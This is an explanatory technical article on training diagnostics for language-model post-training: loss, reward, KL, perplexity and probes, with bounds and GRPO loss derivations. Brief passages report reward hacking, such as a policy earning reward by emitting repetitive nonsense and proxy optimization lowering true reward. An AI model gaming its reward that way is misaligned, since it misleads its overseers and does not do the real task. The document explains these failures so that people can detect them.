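# Training diagnostics that measure a different objective from the one being optimized

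## What a training run optimizes and what its diagnostics compute

A training diagnostic is a number that people compute during or after a machine-learning model's training to judge how the training is going. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, are trained in several stages, and at each stage the trainers adjust the model's weights to improve a different function. The diagnostics they watch often come from another function, such as the one from an earlier stage, a comparison with a frozen copy of the model, or a classifier fitted before the run began. For example, a team training a model to score well with human raters may monitor how well it predicts web pages. Whether this measurement is useful depends on what the team wants to find out, and can't be judged from the shape of the curve.

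### The stages and their objectives

Pretraining comes first. The model processes a very large body of text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The trainers minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next:

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{text}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

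Here θ stands for the weights and T for the length of the text. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source model library, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood of a sequence. A model that gives every token of a passage a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that passage. During pretraining, then, perplexity on fresh web text measures very nearly the same thing as the objective.

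Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. The trainers collect demonstrations, meaning prompts x paired with good responses y, and go on minimizing cross-entropy, this time on the responses:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{demos}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, stresses that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss function as pretraining. The differences are in the data and the mask, which determines which tokens count toward the loss. Trainers leave out the prompt tokens so that the model learns to answer users rather than predict their messages. In conversations with several turns, some trainers count only the last reply and others count every reply, so two runs that both log an "SFT loss" may be averaging over different tokens.

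In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and the trainers score them. The usual name for the model at this stage is the policy, written π, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The standard objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood when the stage began:

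$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{prompts},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reward r can come from a program, such as one that compares a final answer with the known solution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a language model that gives each response a single score. Trainers fit it to pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, treating the difference between the two scores as the log-odds of that preference. If one response scores 3 and another scores 1, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first is about 88%. Adding 10 to every score would leave these chances unchanged, so a mean reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the model's other scores. The reward model is a surrogate, a function that trainers use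 in place of another (here, human judgment) because it is easier to compute or optimize.

The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats. Suppose the reference model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" half the time, and the policy now does so nine times in ten. The KL from policy to reference is then 0.37 nats, while the KL from reference to policy is 0.51, so the direction matters. The version in the objective averages over the policy's own responses and is usually called reverse KL; forward KL averages over the reference model's. Papers use these names inconsistently, so it is safer to copy the formula than the name. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the penalty a reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards,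 uses the same order of policy and reference and calls it forward.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and many recent recipes set it to zero. Lambert lists the 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained with no penalty toward a reference model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common algorithm for this stage, with or without the penalty. For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of responses, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is each response's advantage, and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

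Training recipes combine these stages in different orders. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022 of roughly 10,000 demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against it. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs before a small reinforcement learning stage on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 went from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, back to fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and then to reinforcement learning again. A team that uses one dashboard throughout such a recipe tracks the same metrics while the objective changes several times.

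### Objective, diagnostic and target

The objective in force is the function that the current stage of training optimizes. A diagnostic is any number that someone computes to judge the training, whether or not the training also optimizes it. The target quantity is what the reader of the diagnostic wants to know, such as how well the model answers new prompts or whether it has lost an old skill.

A run's objective has to be read from its configuration and code, because the same quantity can be part of the objective in one run and only a diagnostic in the next. KL to the reference model is part of the objective when β is positive and only a diagnostic when β is zero. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with β set to zero, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL rose and then fluctuated. A flat KL curve in that run would have meant that the policy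 was staying near the reference model without a penalty, whereas with a large β it might mean only that the penalty was keeping it there. Perplexity on pretraining text can also overlap with the objective. InstructGPT's trainers added the log-probability of pretraining text to the reinforcement learning objective to repair drops in performance on public language benchmarks, so web-text perplexity in such a run is no longer independent of what is being optimized. Even the formula in a paper can differ from what the code does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that placing the KL estimate directly in the loss, as GRPO does, gives a biased gradient, so the run does not optimize quite the objective written above.

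The gap between diagnostic and target is harder to see because the target is what a person has in mind. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls one form of this gap "objective mismatch". Engineers commonly took a rising reward as proof that the model was improving. That assumes the reward model's score correlates with later evaluations, which nobody had shown. The reward models of the time agreed with held-out human preferences only 60 to 75% of the time at best.

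*DR Tulu* (2025) reports on training a model to research a question and write a long answer. A version that skipped the initial fine-tuning reached a higher training reward than the version that had it, but did worse on the downstream evaluations. The judge may have been part of the cause. GPT-4.1-mini scored responses during training and various other language models scored them afterwards, so the policy may have learned to write what GPT-4.1-mini in particular scores highly. Among runs that began from the same model, gains in reward usually did go with gains downstream. The reward curve was therefore a fair guide to progress within a run but a poor one for choosing between starting points. Since reward is what the run optimizes, a diagnostic can match the objective exactly and still mispredict downstream performance, so diagnostics should not be judged by whether they match the objective.

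Many useful diagnostics deliberately measure something other than the objective. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on reinforcement learning runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a failure in which the policy learns to get reward by producing repetitive text. The reward stays level or rises, KL climbs, the responses turn into nonsense, and the score from a separate judge falls, usually between steps 50 and 150. The judge's score reveals this failure because training does not optimize it, and adding it to the reward would remove that independence.

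A diagnostic that doesn't measure the training objective can also show whether the policy is changing at all. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which trains models that run their layers repeatedly, uses KL and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient behind each update) for this purpose. In a successful run on grade-school math problems, KL to the reference grew from 0.013 to 0.084 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.6. In a run on competition problems, KL reached only 0.003, with a norm near 0.1. Four further runs at a smaller learning rate ended with KL near 0.0002. The model had hardly changed, so those runs could not test the method on hard tasks. KL was sufficient to show this, although it indicates little about whether answers improved.

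A diagnostic that differs from its target does harm when the reader hasn't noticed the difference. Sometimes the difference comes from simple arithmetic. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning library used for robot tasks among other things, warns that the logged step reward is hard to read as performance because it is divided by episode length, and recommends the unnormalized success rate instead. A reader who sees only the label "reward" could easily mistake a change in episode length for a change in skill.

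### Five facts about every number

The first step in interpreting a curve is to write down five facts about it: the function it plots, the prompts or text it uses, who generated the tokens, which frozen model it depends on, and how the trainer estimates it. Most of these facts can be found in files the run already produces. For example, the trainer in Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* stores each iteration's metrics with the full configuration and a record of local code changes.

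The first step is to identify the function a diagnostic computes, because similar labels can refer to different quantities. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the metric named "kl" compares the policy with the reference model. The two KL metrics in Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* compare the model that generated the responses with the model learning from them, which should be nearly identical. RLinf's "approx_kl" compares the policy before and after an update. NVIDIA's *Metrics* explains that the value its library logs as "kl_penalty" is the divergence itself, with the penalty's coefficient divided out.

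Thresholds for one of these KL measures don't transfer well to another. Thinking Machines reports that training is stable while its KL stays below 0.01, and Verma suggests a ceiling of about 0.5 for KL to the reference model. The successful run in *Closing the Loop* ended with a KL of 0.084 to its reference, which is well under Verma's ceiling but more than eight times the 0.01 limit, so anyone who applied that limit would have stopped the run early.

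Numbers computed from the same transcript may cover different parts of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trains a model that looks things up while it reasons. The loss covers only the tokens the model generated, not the passages it retrieved, and the reward depends only on the final answer. The mask that selects which tokens to count can also be wrong. Verma lists a bug in one training framework that counted padding, the filler after a response, as real tokens whenever a response never reached its end marker. The padding then entered the KL, the advantages and the loss without causing a crash.

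Some diagnostics are averaged over fixed text, and others over text the policy generates. Web pages stay the same from step to step, so a change in perplexity on them comes from the model. When the policy writes the text, the average can change because the policy assigns new probabilities to the same sentences, because it writes different sentences, or both. Entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are, is in the second group. Low entropy means that the model finds its own continuations predictable, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that this does not make them right.

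Many diagnostics also depend on a frozen model. KL is measured against a reference model, and Verma cautions that replacing the reference partway through a run changes what the curve means. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's internal activations, and it depends on the model that supplied the activations it was fitted to. For example, a probe can be fitted to a base model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Teams like to keep such a probe after further training, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) states their assumption that the later model represents harmfulness similarly enough to the base model for the old probe to keep working.

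Shah and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact KL over all possible responses, so every KL curve is an estimate from samples. Reporting conventions also affect what a curve shows. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses probes to predict the positions of objects and of a robot's wrist, and scores them by R², the share of variance a prediction explains. R² can fall without limit when a probe extrapolates badly, so the paper reports −1 for anything lower. This is sensible and openly marked, but a line that stays flat at −1 could hide a large further decline.

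Suppose a team trains a chat model with GRPO against a reward model, using a KL penalty with coefficient β = 0.05 and the starting model as reference. (Hugging Face's trainer sets β to zero by default, and then logs no KL.) The team also tracks perplexity on web text, a harmfulness probe fitted to the base model, and a curvature measure called the local learning coefficient (LLC), which gauges how degenerate a loss function is around the current weights. The team scores the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one; random guessing gives 0.5.

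| Number logged | Function computed | Prompts or text | Who generated the tokens | Frozen model | How estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Negative advantage-weighted probability ratio, plus β times KL | Training prompts in the current batch | The policy | Reward model and reference model | Average over response tokens, with advantages relative to each group |
| Reward | Reward-model score | Training prompts in the current batch | The policy | Reward model | Mean over the sampled responses |
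| KL | Reverse KL between policy and reference | Training prompts in the current batch | The policy | Reference model | Approximation from the sampled tokens |
| Perplexity on web text | Exponential of the average negative log-probability per token | Fixed sample of web pages | Authors of the pages | None | Direct computation on the sample |
| Base-model probe | AUC for harmful against harmless prompts | Fixed set of labeled prompts | Authors of the prompts | Base model, through the probe's weights | Ranking of the labeled prompts by probe score |
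| Curvature (LLC) | Degeneracy of the next-token loss around the current weights | Fixed sample of pretraining text | Authors of the text | None | Rise in loss at weights sampled nearby |

Filling in the grid takes perhaps an hour, and it shows a gap that six healthy curves would not. No row covers the policy's responses to prompts outside the training set, which are presumably what a team about to release a chat model would most like to know about. The loss, the reward and the KL use only the policy's responses to training prompts, while the perplexity, the probe and the LLC use text that the policy did not write. Filling the gap requires a seventh number, from held-out prompts and a judge other than the reward model.

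## When a mismatched diagnostic can be trusted

The team with the six-row grid wants to know a seventh number, the quality of answers to new prompts. If perplexity on web text climbs for a hundred steps, the climb is a side effect of optimizing a different objective, and it may or may not indicate a change in answer quality. Three mathematical results partly answer whether it does. A simple rule gives the direction in which a training step moves any diagnostic, and two well-known inequalities limit how far a target can deviate when a related quantity is small. All three have conditions that ordinary post-training often violates.

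### The effect of one step

Gradient descent lowers an objective L by moving the weights θ a small distance against the gradient ∇L, which is the list of L's slopes in each weight. With learning rate η, the weights move by −η∇L. Any other smooth function D of the same weights then changes by approximately

$$D(\theta - \eta\nabla L) - D(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L, \nabla D\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. When it is positive, the gradients are less than 90 degrees apart and D falls along with L. When it is negative, D rises while L keeps falling. The rule is exact in the limit of very small steps.

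Two weights, x and y, are enough to show how the sign can change during a run. Let

$$L = \tfrac12\left[(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\right], \qquad D = \tfrac12\left[(x-1)^2 + y^2\right]$$

L is lowest at (1, 1) and D at (1, 0), so their minima have the same x but different y. Gradient descent on L from (0, 0) moves along the diagonal through the points (t, t). At (t, t), L equals (1 − t)², D equals ½[(1 − t)² + t²], and the inner product of their gradients is (1 − t)(1 − 2t).

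| t | L | D | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

D falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first half of the path and then rises back to 0.5. The correlation between the two curves is positive up to t = 0.5 and negative afterwards. Over evenly spaced points on the whole path it is 0.25, which describes neither half. An early check would miss the reversal. With a learning rate of 0.1, D reaches its lowest value at step 7, so someone who compared the curves over those seven steps would see both fall at every step and then misread every later one.

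Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2019) note in *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* that a classifier's predictions usually go from nearly uniform to sharply peaked during training. A fixed loss may therefore approximate an evaluation metric well at one stage and badly at another.

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, applied the inner-product rule to training a network on a main task with help from an auxiliary one. They used the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the main gradient (the inner product divided by the two lengths) was not negative. In tests on pairs of image classes, the cosine was higher for similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. However, the method began to block the unhelpful task only at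 around step 15,000, perhaps because cosine estimates from small batches are noisy. Du and colleagues also warn that gradient similarity is local, so a negative cosine at one step does not show that the auxiliary task slows learning overall.

Applying the rule to a language model trained with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient entry by entry, requires comparing ∇D with the actual change in the weights. A harder problem is that the person reading D usually cares about a target Q that is neither the diagnostic nor the objective. D and Q move in the same direction only if ∇L has inner products of the same sign with both of their gradients, and similarity between ∇D and ∇Q doesn't ensure this. For example, if ∇D = (1, 1) and ∇Q = (1, −0.5), the two are 72 degrees apart, yet a step on an objective with gradient (−0.2, 1) lowers D and raises Q. A correlation between D and Q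 from an earlier stage of training can therefore break when the objective changes, even if D and Q remain the same functions.

The rule also gives no information when a diagnostic starts at its minimum. There ∇D is zero, so the change in D depends mainly on the next term in the approximation, which involves curvature. KL to the reference model is zero at the start of a stage and cannot be negative, so it rises as soon as the policy changes on the prompts in question, whether or not the policy is learning anything useful. Web-text perplexity is near its minimum after pretraining, so it will probably rise somewhat for much the same reason.

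### Agreement in ranking, direction and curvature

People can mean different things when they say that two metrics agree. The metrics may rank a set of checkpoints in the same order. Their gradients may point in similar directions, so that one step improves both. Or their Hessians (the matrices of second derivatives) may be close, so that the metrics have similar curvature.

Agreement in ranking is the easiest kind to check, but it is weak evidence for the other kinds of agreement. In the table above, L and D rank the checkpoints at t = 0, 0.25 and 0.5 in the same order, so their rank correlation is perfect. Yet at t = 0.5 their gradients are perpendicular, and the next step raises D. If D ranked every possible setting of the weights in the same order as L, the two gradients would have to point the same way wherever neither is zero. No team can check every setting, and in practice teams compare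 a few dozen checkpoints, mostly from a single training path.

Two objectives can rank all models identically and still differ in curvature. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so the two always agree on which model is better, and their gradients point in the same direction. But at a minimum where cross-entropy is 3 nats and perplexity is about 20, perplexity curves about 20 times as sharply as cross-entropy in every direction. A curvature threshold chosen for one would therefore not work for the other.

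Two objectives can also have the same curvature where their gradients point in different directions. In the example, L and D differ only by ½ − y, which is linear in y, so their Hessians are identical everywhere. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023) use this sort of match in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*. Their algorithm takes curvature from an easy-to-compute proxy and slope from noisy gradients of the true objective, and its speed depends on how far apart the two Hessians can be. For least squares and logistic regression, they show how to build a proxy with exactly the right curvature without using labels. Since a function that contains no information about the right answers can have the same curvature as the loss, curvature alone cannot show whether a model's answers are improving.

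Two objectives may agree exactly in direction at one point and less closely farther from it. Reinforcement learning relies on such a case when the trainer samples responses from one version of the policy, then improves a surrogate objective computed from those samples. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that this surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true improvement at the policy that generated the samples. Away from that policy, the largest error the paper's bounds allow grows with the length of the response and the distance between the policies.

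*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the surrogate's error when the reward cannot exceed 1. For responses of 4,096 tokens with a KL of at most 0.0001 nats at any token, the classical bound is 1,677. The paper's own bounds, in an example where KL over the whole response is 0.01, are 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the two policies. Even these are several times the full range of the reward. These are worst cases, and a stricter per-token limit would shrink them, but at this response length and level of drift, the theory does not guarantee that a better surrogate value means a better policy.

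### From a surrogate loss to an error rate

Some surrogates come with a proof that a value close to the minimum implies a good value of the target. The standard case is a classifier that computes a score f(x) and predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from the sign of the score. The target is the error rate. Because this is hard to minimize directly, trainers minimize a surrogate φ of the product y f(x), such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that for every nonnegative φ

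$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$$

Here R is the error rate and R_φ is the average surrogate loss, both on the same data distribution. The stars mark the lowest values any function could reach. The function ψ depends only on the choice of surrogate loss. The bound is informative exactly when the loss is classification-calibrated. This means that wherever one label is more likely than the other, requiring the score to have the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest achievable average loss.

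For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = |θ|, so the excess error is never larger than the excess loss. To see why, suppose that 80% of the examples with a given input have the label +1. The best score for that input is 1, with an average loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Among scores with the wrong sign, the best is just below 0, with a loss of about 1. The wrong sign therefore adds at least 0.6 to the loss, while it raises the error rate by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. The same reasoning applies to every input, and averaging over inputs gives the bound.

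Other losses give weaker guarantees. An excess loss of 0.05 limits the extra error to 5 percentage points with the hinge loss, but only to 22 with a truncated quadratic loss, where ψ(θ) = θ², and to 31 with the exponential loss. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), proves under mild assumptions that for smooth losses of this family, including the logistic loss usually used for reward models, the bound scales with the square root of the excess loss near zero. Halving the bound therefore requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes smooth losses with linear rates, so the square-root rate of the common choices may be avoidable even with a smooth loss.

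Calibration bounds the error, but the error can still rise while the loss falls. Suppose every input has the 80/20 labels above. A classifier that gives every input a score of 3 has the lowest possible error rate, 20%, but its hinge loss is 0.8, which is 0.4 above the minimum. A second classifier gives half the inputs a score of 1 and the other half a score just below 0. Its excess loss is lower, at 0.3, but its error rate is 50%. Both classifiers satisfy the theorem. The theorem is useful only once the excess loss is small, and checking that requires knowing the lowest achievable loss. With noisy labels, that minimum is above zero and usually unknown.

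The proof also takes the minimum over all functions, but every trainer searches a limited class. Within that class, minimizing a calibrated loss such as hinge loss can select one of the worst classifiers. Suppose the classifiers have the form f(x) = wx, with a single weight w. In 90% of the data, x is 1 and the label is +1; in the other 10%, x is 20 and the label is −1. Any positive w gives an error rate of 10% but incurs a large hinge loss on the points at x = 20. The hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, where the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

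Zhong addresses this with H-consistency bounds, which compare a model only with others in its own class. These bounds include an extra term called the minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss any single model in the class can reach, minus the average loss if the best model in the class could be chosen separately for each input. In the one-weight example, the gap for the hinge loss is 0.945, because some w fits each kind of point perfectly but no single w fits both. Zhong writes that, in general, one cannot hope to estimate or minimize this gap. The gap should matter most for small model classes such as linear probes. Reward models of any size have a similar limit, because a single score per response cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

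The guarantee also depends on the exact target. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) distinguishes consistency, meaning that minimizing the surrogate eventually minimizes the target, from a uniform bound on how fast this happens. The two properties coincide for convex losses in two-class problems, but elsewhere a surrogate may have only the first, and then no particular excess loss corresponds to a particular error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) explains that convex losses lose their consistency when the target counts an error whenever some small change to the input could cause one. A loss that tracks ordinary accuracy well can therefore be a poor guide to robustness on the same inputs.

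### From a small KL to a limit on change

KL to the reference model supports a different guarantee, which needs no correlation with the target. If a reward r lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

If rewards range from 0 to 1, the expected reward of two models can differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL of 0.02 nats per response therefore limits the change in expected reward to 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the whole range, so the inequality no longer rules out any change.

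The earlier yes-or-no example shows how tight the limit can be. The policy went from answering "yes" 50% of the time to 90%, so with a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the average reward would have risen by 0.4. Pinsker's inequality limits the rise to 0.43 using the KL of policy to reference, and to 0.51 using the KL in the other direction. Both limits are valid because total variation is the same in either direction.

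A small KL is useful mainly because the reward in the formula can be any score between 0 and 1, including the refusal rate, a judge's pass rate or something nobody has thought to measure. The inequality doesn't show whether the score rose or fell, and a large KL is not evidence of harm. The limit is wider for scores on a wider scale, so if a reward model's scores span 20 points, a KL of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 2 points.

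The amount of probability that moves limits the reward, and ratios are a poor guide to that amount. Qi and colleagues compare two changes to a token's probability. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 is hundredfold but moves only about 0.01 of the total probability, while a decrease from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 but moves 0.19. PPO, whose update rule GRPO adopts, clips updates according to the ratio. The share of tokens it clips, which many trainers log, therefore doesn't measure how far the policy has moved.

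The KL in the formula is the sum of the KL at every token in the response, so the limit on the change in reward loosens as responses grow. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, write the limit for a response of H tokens as √(H/2 × mean KL per token), multiplied by the range of the reward. With a mean of 0.001 nats per token, the change is limited to 0.1 times the range if responses have 20 tokens, and is not limited at all if they have 2,000. The method in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) rejects responses whose average per-token KL is too high, using an average because it keeps the same scale at every length. This filter does not stop the limit on reward from loosening with length. The method also uses an approximation that is never larger than the full KL, so a high value proves that the policy has moved, but the policy may have moved even when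 the value is low.

**New prompts.** Both guarantees apply only to the distribution of prompts on which the diagnostic was measured. If no prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in the log, the mean KL in deployment is at most c times the logged value. With c = 10, a logged KL of 0.02 nats could be as high as 0.2 in deployment, which raises the limit on the change in reward from 0.1 to 0.32. The excess error in the calibration bound can also grow by a factor of c, provided the correct labels for a given input stay the same. If users send a kind of prompt that the log never contains, no finite c exists and the log gives no limit.

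Luo and colleagues apply this reasoning to skills learned earlier. Bounding the loss on an earlier task requires the KL on that task's prompts, but GRPO computes it on the current prompts. The average KL can mislead even when the prompts don't shift. Li and colleagues describe two policies that differ by 1 nat in one rare context and agree everywhere else. If that context comes up once in a thousand times, the average KL is 0.001 nats.

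A restricted model class severely weakened the calibration bound, but it has no effect here because Pinsker's inequality holds for any two distributions, regardless of how training produced them.

### When a rising proxy takes the target with it

Neither guarantee shows that a target improves when a proxy for it does. For that, one needs some measured agreement between the two, plus a limit on how far the policy moves from where the measurement took place. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy. They then prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. For single responses the argument is short. Put both rewards on a scale where each has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model, and let r now stand for their correlation there. Then

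$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

The first term is the gain that the proxy predicts. The second is an upper limit on the loss from the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't predict. This limit depends on the χ² divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference model, which heavily weights responses that the policy has made many times more likely.

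With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2. At χ² = 4, the same proxy gain gives a lower bound of −0.4, which no longer rules out a true loss. A team that finds a strong correlation at the start of a run can therefore rely on it only as long as the policy moves little for each unit of reward it gains.

KL is an imperfect stand-in for χ². For very small changes, χ² is about twice the KL, but when the KL from policy to reference is 2 nats, χ² is at least 6.4 and may be far larger. Even at 6.4, a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 would have to gain 1.9 standard deviations for the inequality to rule out a loss of true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards in a traffic simulator, a pandemic model, a blood-glucose controller and RLHF. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the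 base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than at the start.

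## Reading the loss curve of a reinforcement learning run

In reinforcement learning, the loss is designed to give a useful gradient, and its value can stay at zero, rise or change sign while the policy improves. People who have trained models on fixed datasets tend to carry over the habit of reading a falling loss as a sign of improvement.

### A loss built for its gradient

A trainer can't differentiate the reward itself, which comes from a program or another model after the policy has sampled a response. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem with an identity:

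$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side depends only on sampled responses, their rewards and the gradients of their log-probabilities. Automatic differentiation software requires a function to differentiate, so the programmer supplies −r(y) log π(y), averaged over the batch. Its gradient is the one the trainer wants, with the sign reversed for minimization. Its value is a reward multiplied by a log-probability, which does not estimate anything the team cares about.

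OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a course on reinforcement learning, lists two differences between a policy gradient loss and an ordinary loss. First, the data depend on the weights, because each batch has to come from the latest policy. Second, the loss value does not approximate the expected reward, even on average. Only the gradient matches, and only at the weights that produced the batch. For example, a response with a reward of −1 contributes its own log-probability to the loss, and log-probabilities have no lower limit. A trainer who kept optimizing on the same batch could push the loss toward minus infinity by making that response ever less likely, regardless of what the policy wrote instead. The course concludes that "the loss function means nothing." That is right about performance, but the loss value can still expose a bug.

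### What GRPO prints

For GRPO, a short derivation gives the printed value exactly. In the algorithm's original form, the loss for a group of G responses to one prompt is

$$L = \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{G}, \qquad \ell_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\left[\beta\, k_{i,t} - A_i\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t})}\right]$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss for response i, T_i is the number of tokens in that response, A_i is its advantage, k is the estimated KL to the reference model at one token, and π_old is the policy that generated the responses. (Clipping, which limits the ratio, has no effect yet.) If the trainer makes one update per batch, π_θ and π_old are still the same model when it computes the loss, so every ratio is 1. Averaging A_i over the tokens of its own response just gives A_i. The advantages in a group sum to zero, because the trainer subtracted the group's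 mean from every reward. Only the penalty is left:

$$L = \beta \times \text{mean KL}$$

If four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the population standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which average to zero. With β = 0.04 and a mean KL of 0.05, the printed loss is 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0 would give the same printed loss at the same KL.

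The policy still learns, because a ratio with a value of 1 can have a nonzero slope. Suppose a policy with a single weight θ answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and "yes" is correct. At θ = 0 it answers "yes" half the time, and a batch of yes, no, no, yes has the advantages above. With no KL penalty, the loss is zero, but its slope in θ is −0.5. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 62%, and the loss on the next batch is again zero.

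When β is positive, the loss curve is therefore the KL curve multiplied by a constant, so it contains no additional information. It starts at zero and rises as the policy learns, but it also rises when the policy drifts without improving.

In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user of Hugging Face's training library TRL asked whether a model had trained at all, since the logged loss was 0.0 at every step. The reward was not zero, and the final summary gave a loss of about 0.0000217. Another user multiplied the last logged KL, 0.00055, by the default β at the time, 0.04, and got 0.000022, nearly the same value. The gradient norm had stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the weights were changing.

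### Averaging over tokens makes the loss track length

The cancellation depends on giving every response equal weight. Many trainers now give every token equal weight instead, dividing the sum over all tokens by the total number of tokens. Long responses then count for more, and the advantages no longer cancel. In the example, let the two correct answers have 200 tokens each and the two wrong ones 100. The advantage term is

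$$-\frac{2 \times 200 \times (+1) + 2 \times 100 \times (-1)}{600} = -0.33$$

before the KL penalty. Other combinations of accuracy and length, again before the penalty, give the following values.

| Correct answers out of four | Tokens per correct answer | Tokens per wrong answer | Mean reward | Loss, averaged per response | Loss, averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
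| 2 | 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 200 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a constant reward of 0.5, the loss is −0.33 if correct answers are twice as long as wrong ones, zero if they are the same length, and +0.33 if they are half as long. If correct answers have a fixed length of 200 and wrong ones 100, the loss rises from −0.33 to −0.25 to zero as the policy goes from two correct answers out of four to three to four, so it looks worse as the policy improves. The loss is also zero when every answer in the group is wrong. For pass-or-fail rewards with a success rate p in the group, the loss is −√(p(1 − p)) times the average length of correct answers minus that of wrong answers, divided by the average length of all answers.

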